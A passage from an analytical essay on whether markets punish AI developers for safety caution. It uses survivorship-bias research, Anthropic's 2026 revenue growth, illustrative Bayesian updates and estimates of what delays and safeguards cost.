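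He also stresses that performance is relative. The retailer Kmart improved its stock control and logistics in the 1990s and still went bankrupt, because Walmart and Target improved faster. Anthropic's rise could therefore be due as much to OpenAI's errors as to anything Anthropic did, including its safety work.

### The companies nobody remembers

Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, points out that people learn about management from the companies they can see, which are mostly survivors. A risky practice can therefore seem to improve performance even if it makes no difference on average.

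Suppose 100 developers each spread their money over several products and end up with $100 million in sales. Another 100 each spend all their money on one product. Half of those close, and the other half reach $200 million in sales. Counting the closed companies as zero, average sales are $100 million in both groups, but anyone who looks only at survivors will conclude that betting on one product doubles a company's sales.

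Denrell names concentrated spending, which many commentators admire in Anthropic, as one of the practices that this bias makes look better than they are. The bias could do the same for costly caution. Holding back the first Claude for nearly a year was risky for a small company. If ten other companies had done the same and run out of money, hardly anyone would now cite them.

Stanford GSB (2004), in an account of Denrell's work, adds that unsuccessful strategies disappear from view when companies abandon them. A developer that quietly stopped marketing itself on safety would disappear from the record, just as one that closed would. Listing companies by what they promised at the start reduces this problem, but only for companies prominent enough to find.

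Careless developers that failed are also missing. Without them, no one can calculate whether careful developers fail more often than careless ones, and selection arguments depend on that comparison.

### How large a cost could go unnoticed?

From the end of 2025 to the end of October 2026, Anthropic's revenue run-rate rose ninefold, from $9 billion to $81 billion, while OpenAI's rose about 2.5-fold. If Anthropic's safety practices held back its growth by a tenth, that effect would be small compared with the difference in growth between the two companies.

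| | Run-rate after ten months | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | $81 billion | 9-fold |
| Without safety costs, if they removed a tenth of the dollars gained | $89 billion | 9.9-fold |
| Without safety costs, if they cut the monthly growth rate by a tenth | $101 billion | 11.2-fold |

In the last row, Anthropic would have grown by 27.3% a month instead of 24.6%. The difference compounds to $20 billion a year, more than three times Anthropic's revenue in 2024 and 2025 combined. An outsider would still see a careful company growing several times as fast as its main rival.

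Detecting a loss of a tenth would require knowing how fast Anthropic would otherwise have grown, and nobody has predicted its growth with anything near that accuracy. Presentations to investors projected $26 billion of revenue for 2026, according to Dubach, but Anthropic booked $33.2 billion in the first nine months. As late as June, Rolfes expected between $35 billion and $44 billion for the year, but one more quarter at October's pace would bring the total to about $53 billion. Extrapolating from the first quarter would have given far too high a figure. DoNews reports that Amodei said growth at that quarter's pace would multiply revenue by 80 over the year.

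The cost of safety measures is just as hard to find in the accounts. Sacra's figures imply that Anthropic spent about 72 cents on computing and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter, 48 cents in the second and 58 cents in the third. A safety filter that raised this spending by 1% would have added about half a cent per dollar of revenue, while the total rose by ten cents between the second and third quarters.

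These calculations don't show that safety held Anthropic back. The same noise would hide a benefit of similar size.

### How much should one success change a belief?

Someone who starts out unsure whether markets punish care can use Bayes' rule to update that belief:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the success if markets punish care / chance if they do not).

The answer depends on how strongly care affects a company's chances of success compared with everything else. Here are some invented probabilities for someone who starts out 50% confident that markets punish care.

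| Assumption | Chance of such a success if markets punish care | Chance if they do not | Belief in punishment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care matters a great deal | 10% | 30% | 25% |
| Other advantages matter much more | 25% | 30% | 45% |
| Companies escape punishment by dropping costly care | 30% | 30% | 50% |

With the first pair of chances, the odds fall from 1:1 to 1:3, so the company's success is strong evidence against the selection argument. But if a lead in coding and plentiful capital would probably have made the company succeed anyway, the odds fall only to 5:6. The last row applies to the version of the argument in which competition changes companies instead of shrinking them. Under that version, the company's success does not change the odds.

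A person who began 80% sure that being careful hurts a company commercially would drop to 57% on the first assumption and 77% on the second. Two reasonable people could therefore watch Anthropic become the industry leader and still disagree about selection arguments almost as much as before.

The 45% row seems closer to Anthropic's case than the 25% row, since Anthropic's other advantages were large and most of its measured safety costs were small. Failures of small companies are no more informative. Suppose a developer with $10 million had a 5% chance of reaching the frontier if markets punish care and a 10% chance if they don't. If we first thought it 50% likely that markets punish care, the developer's closure would raise that only to 51%.

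### Scarcer money and dearer safeguards

Nearly all the evidence comes from years when investors were eager to fund AI. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had spent hardly any of their money by October, so it did not have to choose between safeguards and paying its staff. Pejic describes Anthropic and OpenAI before the listing as "just a single bear market away from falling behind". He notes that interest rates have since risen and that political hostility to AI is growing.

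Investors' enthusiasm could plausibly fall sharply. In Rolfes's worst case, published in June, weak profit margins would make Anthropic worth 70% to 81% less than its valuation at the time. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra, so it could now pay for a safeguard costing $1 billion a year without asking investors for more. But if sales stopped growing, that safeguard would have to compete for money with computing bills the company cannot cancel.

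Research on ordinary companies provides only weak evidence of this kind of confounding. In Waddock and Graves's data, companies with more debt tended to score worse on conduct, but the relationship was mostly not statistically significant.

A shortage of money would not necessarily favour the least careful developer. OpenAI loses much more money than Anthropic, and Pejic thinks OpenAI would struggle to sell shares at an acceptable price. In a downturn, the company with the weakest finances would have to cut spending first, whatever its attitude to safety. Less money would also mean fewer new data centres and perhaps a slower race, which would make waiting less dangerous for everyone.

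A more serious problem is extrapolating from Anthropic's record to more burdensome safeguards. Its filters now add about 1% to computing costs, and its longest recent delay lasted two months. Neither is much evidence of how a developer would fare commercially with a safeguard that took up a quarter of its computing power or kept its best model off the market for a year.

Fast growth makes ordinary bills easier to pay but delays particularly expensive. If a delay pushes back a developer's whole growth curve, the developer loses more when the curve is steeper.

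| Length of delay | Sales below the original path, at Anthropic's 2026 growth rate | Sales below the original path, at 25% growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 20% | 2% |
| Six months | 73% | 11% |

This calculation is close to a worst case, since a delay to one product rarely stops all growth. Anthropic lost far less by withholding Mythos because customers kept buying its other models. However, the calculation leaves out customers who would move to a rival and stay there.

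You and Bye think growth may soon slow as the market matures, though they do not rule out another surge. Slower growth would make delays cost developers less, but they would have to win more of their new business from each other, and market growth would hide less of the business lost to a safeguard that annoyed customers. Customers also have more alternatives. Sacra reports that American hosting companies already offer Kimi K3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, without storing any data. A business that finds the leading developers' safeguards too expensive can run a model like that under its own rules.
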